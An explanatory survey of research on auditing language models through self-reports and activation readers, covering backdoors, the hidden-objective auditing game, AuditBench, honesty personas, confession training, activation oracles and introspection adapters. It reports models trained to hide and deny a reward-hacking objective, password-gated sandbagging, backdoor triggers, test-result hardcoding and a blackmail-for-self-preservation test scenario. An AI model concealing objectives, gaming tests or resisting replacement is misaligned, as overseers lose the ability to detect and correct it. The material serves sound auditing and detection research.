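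Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a less impressive explanation for the reports about insecure code. The models' original training text may already link unsafe code with talk of writing dangerous code, so training on one would make the other more likely. Research on the mechanism partly fits this explanation. In experiments with risky, safe and backdoored models, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that a LoRA adapter on a single layer could produce this kind of generalisation, and that it seemed to learn a steering vector. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) nearly reproduced the self-reports with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, or with one vector.

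If fine-tuning added a vector for "risk" to everything the model reads, the model would choose the bolder bet and also call itself bold, without ever examining its own choices. This would be good news for an auditor, because the report and the habit would have the same cause, and removing the vector would remove both. These experiments show that a single vector is enough to produce both effects, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning works this way.

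### Reporting preferences as numbers

Plunkett and colleagues tested self-reports that are much harder to get right by association. They invented 100 shopping decisions, each for a different character, and gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100. The character always chooses the option with the higher total:

*U* = Σ *ωᵢoᵢ*

Here *oᵢ* is the option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable, and *ωᵢ* is the weight the character gives that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

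Here is an invented example, in which the model is choosing a flat for Macbeth.

| Attribute | Weight the model uses | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 50 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −10 |
| Natural light | 40 | 60 |
| Quiet | 20 | −50 |
| Walkability | −30 | 0 |

Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height, flat B scores 0.4 and 0.2, and they match on everything else. On those two attributes, A gets 72 − 48 = 24 points and B gets 32 − 12 = 20, so the model picks A. By watching many such choices, the researchers can estimate the weights it uses. In a fresh conversation, they ask it how heavily it weighs each attribute, then compare the two sets of weights:

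*r* = Σ(*uᵢ* − *ū*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*uᵢ* − *ū*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

where *u* stands for the weights used and *s* for those stated. Both columns in the example average 10. The top of the fraction comes to 5,500 and the two sums underneath to 12,400 and 8,200, so *r* is about 0.55.

That is close to GPT-4o's actual score of 0.54 across all 500 weights (GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50). At this level, a model can get the general picture right, such as Macbeth wanting space and light, but still have a particular preference backwards, as with quiet. The measure is also unaffected by scale, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would score a perfect 1.

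Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats can't explain their reports after fine-tuning. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people on similar tasks, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters with no implanted preferences. For these, the models relied on their own ideas about what each character would like, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. The correlation between the weights they used and the weights they stated rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70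 in GPT-4o-mini.

This last result is encouraging, since most behaviour auditors care about is not implanted. But it's weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first, because common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choices and the reports. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this of Qwen3 models, nearly all of which gave reports better than chance before any fine-tuning. Another model with the same common sense might have described GPT-4o's choices just as well. The training may mainly have taught GPT-4o how to express its hunches on a scale from −100 to 100.

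### Stored, simulated or monitored

Binder's results are hard to explain with stored facts, because a model can't have memorised the second character of its response to every possible prompt. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out its response in the earlier layers and extracting the property it was asked about in the later ones. This would explain why models fail to predict properties of stories and reviews they would write, which are too long to work out before the first word of the answer.

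Simulation is a poor explanation for the preference reports. To recover five weights that way, a model would have to simulate many choices and fit a regression to them before it began to answer. Plunkett and colleagues allow for a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning on the choices also disposed the model to describe them accurately, in which case it would be repeating stored self-knowledge.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs of such a separate description inside Qwen3-32B. They trained small adapters on one character each and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks were more alike in models that reported accurately (average cosine similarity 0.34) than in models that reported badly (0.08). The accurate models relied most on layer 38 for both tasks. The others also relied most on layer 38 for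 reporting, but on layer 49 for choosing, so their reports about their preferences were apparently based on the wrong layer.

This suggests that an accurate report draws on the same stored preferences that drive the choices. However, all 32 accurate models were built on a later training checkpoint than the 32 inaccurate ones, so the difference might come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. In a second experiment, Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it became markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Restricting training to the earlier layers seems to have put the preferences where the model could use them in a report.

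None of these results requires live monitoring, in which a model observes its own decision while making it. Lindsey describes tests by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. The models did barely better than chance, whereas a model capable of live monitoring might be expected to know the answer.

### Behaviour behind a narrow trigger

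A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will leave it out of the question, so the behaviour stays inactive. The model would then find nothing unusual by simulating its response to an ordinary prompt or by monitoring itself as it answers. Only stored self-knowledge could help, but the training examples all go from the trigger to the behaviour, and the auditor wants the model to start from the behaviour and name the trigger.

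*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests this directly. Its prompt explains what a backdoor is, then tells the model to examine itself, reason about what it finds and propose possible triggers. One form of supervised fine-tuning was not enough to make backdoored models name their triggers.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) followed self-reports while a model was learning a backdoor. It measured the strength of the backdoor as the difference between the average behaviour score with the trigger and without it:

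*m* = *s̄*(trigger) − *s̄*(no trigger)

The reporting rate stayed near zero until the model had acquired the behaviour, then jumped above 0.50 once *m* reached about 0.70. If the reports merely echoed the training data, they should have appeared as soon as the model saw it. Models can therefore report some triggered behaviours, and the reports depend on what the model has learned to do. It is less clear how much a trigger lowers the reporting rate compared with the same habit without one. A model with a half-learned backdoor would probably deny having one, even if the trigger already worked some of the time.

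## What can auditors learn by questioning a model or reading its activations?

Researchers who implant a backdoor know what to ask about, but investigators in an alignment audit look for behaviour that nobody has described to them, in a model that may have nothing wrong with it. Behaviour is easiest to find when the model doesn't hide it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A human working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models.

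### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested auditors on a model that concealed something. They call this an auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known problem and other teams try to find the problem without being told what it is.

The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The builders trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. One of the supposed flaws was that reward models give very low scores to any answer admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was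 also a way of pursuing it.

Three of the four human teams found the objective. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same game to an AI agent, which can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. The agent won only 13% of the time, and it often lost because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were crucial to winning, but an outside auditor may have neither.

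Questioning was much less productive. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Before they trained it to deny its objective, it explained when questioned that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. After the denial training, it almost never confessed, even when the automated interrogator had already been told the objective.

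They also tried two indirect methods, asking the model to write the user's next message and asking it to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. In the original game, these had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, both methods worked before the denial training but almost never worked afterwards. The objective still left a trace in the activations. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features, had one feature that became active both where the model exploited a flaw and on the documents describing the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether auditors would have understood what the feature meant.

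### AuditBench

A single game can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench's builders implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways (by demonstrations or by documents), then made two versions of each resulting model, using a different method to train each version not to confess, for a total of 56 models. One method was the supervised fine-tuning on rewritten confessions described earlier. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it made models confess less often.

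The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten predictions, and another model judges whether any of them matches the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool. Allowing ten predictions makes success easier than in a real audit, where somebody would have to check each prediction.

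| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without automated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target with an "honesty" vector | 22.3% |

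The three best tools use a second model to write a varied set of prompts, run the target on all of them and return the results. The gains came mostly on models trained on documents, where automated text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. This may be because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will readily write more of them. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a suspicious behaviour arose can't tell which of these results applies.

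Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle (explained below). But it found it in 15 with automated prefilling. On models trained with KTO, the activation tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

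Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could surface the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

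In other runs, the agent had the evidence but misread it. One target grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

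A weak investigator may explain some of this, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that aids such as automated prompts may matter less as agents become more capable. Even so, a tool's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help in an audit.

### Getting past a denial

A direct question works only if the model has the information and will disclose it. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as an admission that it has an unusual habit, and lets the model continue. This removes the second requirement but not the first. A model with no unusual habit still has to finish the sentence, so it may make one up. Claude did much the same when researchers began its reply by saying it had detected a thought, and it went on to name an elephant.

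Asking a model to write the user's messages doesn't depend on its self-knowledge. One AuditBench behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, because the model was reproducing the kind of user that appeared in its training data. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations.

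Honesty training tries to make models more willing to disclose what they know. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives. Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that training for honesty in ordinary chats can also improve self-reports. Both approaches assume that the model already knows what it is hiding.

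### A second personality

Dietz and colleagues train a separate "honest persona" to review a model's answers. The persona is a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model responds, so training it can't make the model worse at its ordinary work. After the response, the software switches the adapter on and adds a prompt, which might announce that the model's personality has changed and tell it to review its answer honestly. The persona then writes a review that ends with PASS or FAIL.

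Training the persona requires examples of faults that the model knew about but a reader would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault. If the task was to review a user's essay, the second prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. Claude then compared the responses, knowing which prompt had produced each one, and wrote the reviews that the persona learned to imitate.

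They tested the method on the replicated auditing-game model, using responses of which half exploited an invented flaw.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The headline figure of 96% is the average of the last row. An ordinary Llama with no knowledge of the invented flaws caught nearly half of the exploiting responses from the text alone, so the 96% doesn't come entirely from hidden knowledge. An ordinary Llama with the same training in reviewing might have caught more.

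The written reviews are better evidence. They named specific flaws, for example "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", and often mentioned the fictional Oxford study credited with discovering them. None of the persona's training examples contained these flaws. When Dietz and colleagues switched the persona on in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, it often listed several. So the persona has access to what the model learned about reward models. But it could be recalling the documents and recognising the flaws they describe in the response, without access to why the model wrote it.

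Another result supports this interpretation. The persona is most accurate when it re-reads the conversation with the adapter on, which slightly changes the activations. A version that keeps the original activations should be better at reporting the model's actual reasoning, but it averaged only 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure how much a persona relies on surface cues. They trained one Gemma model on reviews of its own responses and another on reviews of Qwen's responses, then swapped the system prompts so that they no longer matched the responses. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for the first model and 4.5 for the second. The second model can't have any memory of writing Qwen's responses, so they attribute its fall to surface cues and the remainder to self-knowledge:

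9.2 − 4.5 = 4.7 points

They call this estimate approximate. It suggests that self-knowledge and surface cues matter about equally.

The method fails when the model doesn't represent its behaviour as wrong. The persona was very bad at detecting fabricated statistics unless it had trained on them, although it generalised well to other faults that weren't in its training. A model may represent that it is flattering a user, but not that a number it made up is false.

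### Training models to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to report on its own answers. After answering, the model receives a system message with instructions to report what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did, and any doubts or conflicts. A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward the model earned for the answer.

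A model could try to fool the judge of its confessions too. If a false confession succeeds with probability *q* and the judge accepts an honest one with probability *p*, honesty gets more reward on average whenever *p* > *q*. Barak and colleagues expect this to hold even for a judge that is fooled half the time, because a model that cheated on purpose can easily point to evidence of the cheating. A model can usually admit failure even on a hard task that it may be unable to solve honestly.

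They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model was asked to write sentences of 12 and 18 words, but it learned to add "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, and the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

Confessions also depend on self-knowledge. Models are more likely to give a false confession when they misunderstood the task than when they intentionally broke the rules. They may also leave out problems that the report doesn't ask about, which is a serious limit for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model can use its earlier activations, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this makes the model more accurate about its own answers than about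 another model's, so it may only be re-reading its answer carefully.

### Models that read activations

If a target model can't or won't answer, an auditor can copy its activations and give them to another model to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and it usually starts as a copy of the target. Anthropic describes an oracle whose prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one of the target's activations to the oracle's residual stream at an early layer, much as in concept injection. The oracle then answers an ordinary question in words. Its training tasks are answering questions about the target's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the token that an activation came from.

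One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers gave the oracle the activations from the token that opens the assistant's turn and asked it for the secret word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, although they had trained only on the original model, not the fine-tuned copies.

Anthropic warns that an oracle may infer things that the target has not. For example, the target might represent several clues that a user is Irish without combining them, and an oracle could draw the conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief.

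Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

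*L* = average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. They measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. They often include false details about the text, such as a Korean historical source that it never mentions. Their general themes are more reliable, especially when the same claim recurs across several tokens.

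Descriptions of a model's activations are most useful to an audit when they reveal something the model doesn't write. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly whether Claude believed that, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how likely Claude was to suspect a test, for example by making scenarios more realistic, and the descriptions changed as expected. In 50 transcripts from real coding work, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in only 2, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

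Agents playing the hidden-objective game found the cause of the model's behaviour more often with this tool than with other tools. They could succeed without access to the model's training data.

### Text inversion

Even when an activation reader answers correctly, an auditor may learn nothing about the target model that they couldn't have learned from the transcript. Activations contain a lot of information about the nearby text, so the reader may reconstruct that text and answer from it, which is called text inversion.

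*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares two older kinds of activation reader with a model given only the text, using questions such as which currency a country uses.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained reader | 38% | 27% |
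| Same model, given only the text | 64% | 68% |

The activations therefore added nothing overall. To show that the text could be recovered from the activations, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct it and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for the trained reader. The reader did better on questions about which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76%). When a reader had learned facts that the target hadn't, it often reported them as the target's knowledge.

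*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested newer oracles on tasks where nearby text couldn't help. In one task, the target worked on a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, and the researchers chose passages of its reasoning that were worded identically in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. When asked to predict the answer to a sum before the target wrote it, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers. It also had trouble telling whether the target had changed an answer to please the user when the written reasoning didn't mention the user.

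### Better tests and better oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that the poor result on flattery came largely from the oracle's tendency to answer "no". On a similar task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its scores for "yes" and "no" separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.83. This tendency resembles the default "no" that hides some detections in concept injection. It may not fully explain the flattery result, because that test also used AUROC and the oracle reached only 0.60.

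They also changed how they trained the oracle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the activations on the first part, so reconstructing that part's text helped less. With this and other changes, such as using activations from several layers, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They describe the capability gain as marginal but say the oracle became substantially more usable because its answers were less vague.

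Sampling an oracle repeatedly can also filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. That left about a fifth of the cases, a trade an auditor could accept when avoiding false leads matters more than getting an answer in every case.

The clearest evidence against text inversion comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained these words. Descriptions of a copy's activations included its own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Since the text was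 identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The verbalizers that wrote the descriptions were trained only on the original models. The results show that a verbalizer can recover a concealed word, but a word the model is actively hinting at is probably easier to recover than a habit that appears only in rare situations.

### Why a reader is not a self-report

When a model reports on itself, its own layers have to turn the relevant fact into an answer, and training the model to deny the fact can interfere with that step. An activation reader needs only the target model's activations, which can come from any text, so it can work even when the target won't or can't describe what they contain. But the fact has to be present in the activations the auditor collects, so a backdoor may leave little to read if its trigger never appears.

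When researchers asked activation oracles about topics censored in Chinese models, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the target model was hiding anything unless the same oracle fails to give that answer without the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this comparison as a standard check.

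A reader that starts as a copy of a suspect model can also inherit that model's concealment. Researchers took copies of Qwen3-8B that concealed a word and trained them as oracles. These oracles were bad at reporting that word but read others well. A probe could find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had read it but not reported it. Oracles trained from the original Qwen3-8B could report it. An auditor who has a version of the model from before the suspicious training should therefore build the reader from that version.

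## How does an introspection adapter make a model describe what it learned?

Training a model to describe what it learned requires examples of correct descriptions, which nobody has for most fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats knows what it meant to teach, but not whether the model also became more flattering or less willing to refuse dangerous requests, which is why it might want an audit. Shenoy and colleagues say that training for introspection has been hard to scale because these correct descriptions are missing.

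Finding out what an existing model has learned is hard, so one solution is to choose a behaviour and train it into a copy of a model, which is fairly easy. A description of that behaviour then serves as the correct answer. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning, where the "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

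### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each trained to favour one topic only after a trigger. One copy compared language models to basketball stars if the user's message began "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally. To keep the topic hidden, the researchers penalised each copy for departing from the original model's answers when the trigger was wrong or missing. They then trained one LoRA adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

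A judge scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The score stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though the adapter's training included no invisible-character triggers. An agent built on GPT-5.1 did poorly at the same task, even with up to 100 queries to the original model and the copy. Text inversion can't explain the adapter's success, because every copy got the same question and only the weights differed.

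The researchers also trained copies of the model on news, each on 100 stories expanded from a single headline. They spread out the headline's content so that no single sentence revealed it. Another adapter had to produce the headline. This also worked, but neither adapter worked on the other's task.

| Adapter (Qwen3-4B) | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
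| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training data. Each adapter was also trained on only one question, so it may have learned to turn one kind of weight change into one kind of answer.

When the researchers trained an adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. They suggest, partly as speculation, that triggers are harder to recover than behaviours. A backdoored model may resemble a program that checks a password, which can store its response in readable form but the password only in scrambled form.

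### Eight families of behaviour

Shenoy and colleagues kept the basic method but used larger models, much more varied behaviours and a second stage of training. They consider the larger models the most important change. They produced an introspection adapter, a single LoRA adapter that an auditor attaches to a fine-tuned model before asking it about its behaviour.

They made 682 fine-tuned copies in eight families, though most of their adapters trained on only some of the families.

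| Family | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Medical expert who puts safety first |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
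| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |

For example, to make a car adviser that plays down safety faults, the researchers gave the starting model a system prompt telling it to behave this way, collected its answers, had another model discard those that didn't comply, and fine-tuned a copy on the rest. They labeled each copy with a first-person description of its behavior, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm", and paired the label with about 100 questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts.

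Shenoy and colleagues varied the questions by family. For instance, they asked copies with heuristics which heuristics they used for a given kind of task. The wording could therefore hint at the family during training, but not at the particular behaviour. For models from outside the training families, they used a mixture of questions.

An adapter might also succeed by detecting accidental traces of how the researchers built a copy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows why this is a concern, and Shenoy and colleagues took several precautions against it. A model told to follow a heuristic often mentions it, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the answers to remove any mention of the heuristic but keep the choice and the reasoning. Otherwise, the copy would have trained on something close to its own label. Each backdoored copy also trained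 on 1,000 ordinary answers to prompts with the wrong trigger, half of them with triggers from other copies, so an odd phrase in the training data didn't always go with a behaviour. For rare quirks, only 6% to 15% of a copy's 10,000 training examples showed the quirk.

Some copies trained to have rare quirks never showed them in testing. Shenoy and colleagues kept these copies because leaving them out made little difference to the adapter. But their labels still describe the quirks the researchers tried to teach them. An adapter that learns from these labels could report what was in a model's training data even when the model didn't pick up the behaviour, which would mislead an auditor.

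### One adapter for every copy

During training, each layer that the adapters modify adds together three contributions:

*h* = *Wx* + *Δᵢx* + *Ax*

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W* is the original weights, *Δᵢ* is the correction that implanted behaviour *i*, and *A* is the introspection adapter. *W* and *Δᵢ* stay frozen. Training changes only *A*, which is the same for every copy. It minimises this loss:

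*L*(*A*) = −average of log *p*(*y* | *q*; *M* + *Δᵢ* + *A*)

*M* is the starting model, *q* is a question and *y* is the correct answer. For the car adviser, *q* might be "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?" and *y* might be "I play down safety faults in cars". Then *p* is the probability that the car adviser gives that answer with the adapter attached. If training raises *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred, the loss on this example falls from 13.8 to 4.6. At each step, the software picks several copies and several questions for each, then adjusts *A* to reduce the average loss.

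Training on all the copies together matters because no single answer is right for all of them. An adapter that always made the model report playing down car faults would have a low loss on the car adviser and a very high one on the copy that mentions tidal pools. *M* and *A* are the same in every copy, and the question may be too, so the adapter can get a low loss on all of them only by making the answer depend on *Δᵢ*. When it can't do this, it gets the lowest loss by making the model report a behaviour that was common in training, which is one likely source of false reports.

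### Learning from wrong reports

This training raises the probability of correct answers but doesn't use the adapter's own mistakes, so Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They held back 10% of the behaviours from the first stage, attached the adapter to copies of the model trained to have those behaviours, and had a model score the resulting reports from 1 to 10. Reports scored 7 or more if they named the right behaviour, 3 or 4 if they were generic, such as "I try to be helpful", and 1 or 2 if they described an unrelated behaviour.

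In each pair, the preferred report *y*⁺ scored at least 7 and the rejected report *y*⁻ scored at least 2 points lower. The researchers also added the true description, with a score of 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours, with a score of 1. The standard DPO loss for a pair is:

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *p*₀ is a report's probability before this stage and *p* is its probability now, *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the accurate report becomes more probable, relative to the inaccurate one, than it was before this stage. Using copies that were not in the first stage was probably important, because the adapter had already trained on the right answers for the first-stage copies and would have made fewer mistakes on them.

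To measure the effect of DPO, Shenoy and colleagues trained two adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on the same seven families, one with DPO and one without. They compared the adapters' verbalization rates, the share of answers that correctly state the implanted behaviour. DPO raised the rate on both held-out behaviours and AuditBench, with larger gains on AuditBench and the obscured-harm family. They think DPO works by suppressing invented behaviours. That seems plausible, but the verbalization rate counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became less misleading. The result resembles the one from concept injection, where OLMo learned to tell injected trials from controls only when its training contrasted better answers with worse ones.

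### Size and variety

With an adapter, larger models describe what they learned much more often. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three Qwen3 models on the same five families, without DPO. On held-out behaviours, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the 0.6B model to 77.3% for the 14B model. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so larger models benefit more from the training but are no more likely to describe what they learned without it.

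Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on preferences without training them to report those preferences. Only the 32B model began to describe its implanted preferences accurately, while the 4B and 8B models tended to report the reverse of the preferences they acted on. The tasks differ too much from those in the adapter experiments for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that an adapter can get useful reports from models too small to develop them unaided.

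Training on more families also helps, up to a point. Using Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on one, three, five or seven families, and averaged over different choices of family where they could. The rate on held-out behaviours rose from 20.5% with one family to 64.4% with seven, though some of that gain may come from training on more of the families in the test. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one family to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. An eighth or ninth family of the same sort would probably add little on AuditBench, which is the better guide to an unfamiliar model. An organisation worried about a particular kind of behaviour can still include that kind in the training.

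The number of examples within each family matters less. Llama 70B adapters trained on 40% of the behaviours in each family did as well on AuditBench as those trained on all of them, and nearly as well on held-out behaviours. Reducing the training samples from 100 to 12 lowered a Qwen3-14B adapter's verbalization rate by only 6%. So for a fixed budget, it seems better to cover many families with fewer copies in each.

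Adding harmless behaviours to an adapter's training can make it worse at reporting harmful ones. Shenoy and colleagues trained Llama 70B adapters on the eight families, leaving out a different one each time. On the AuditBench models with misaligned behaviours, including the benign roles cut the average verbalization rate from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on so many harmless copies biases the adapter against reporting harm. But only one combination leaves out the benign roles, so the 40.5% seems to come from a single adapter, and they note that results vary between training runs. An adapter trained on fewer harmless models may also be more likely to report harm whether or not it is there. This would raise its score on AuditBench, where every model has something to report, but would be a serious drawback when auditing a model that might be harmless.

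Adapters can also learn to answer yes-or-no questions. When Shenoy and colleagues added these to the training, a Llama 70B adapter correctly identified whether the model had a described behaviour more than 90% of the time. An auditor could use such questions to check an open-ended report, but the report and the answers come from the same adapter and might share its errors.

### Drawing out an ability or building one

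Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter draws out an ability the model already has. Their main evidence is that very small adapters also work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of the full rank-16 adapter, which covers every layer. Adding a single vector at layer 20 raised the verbalization rate to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

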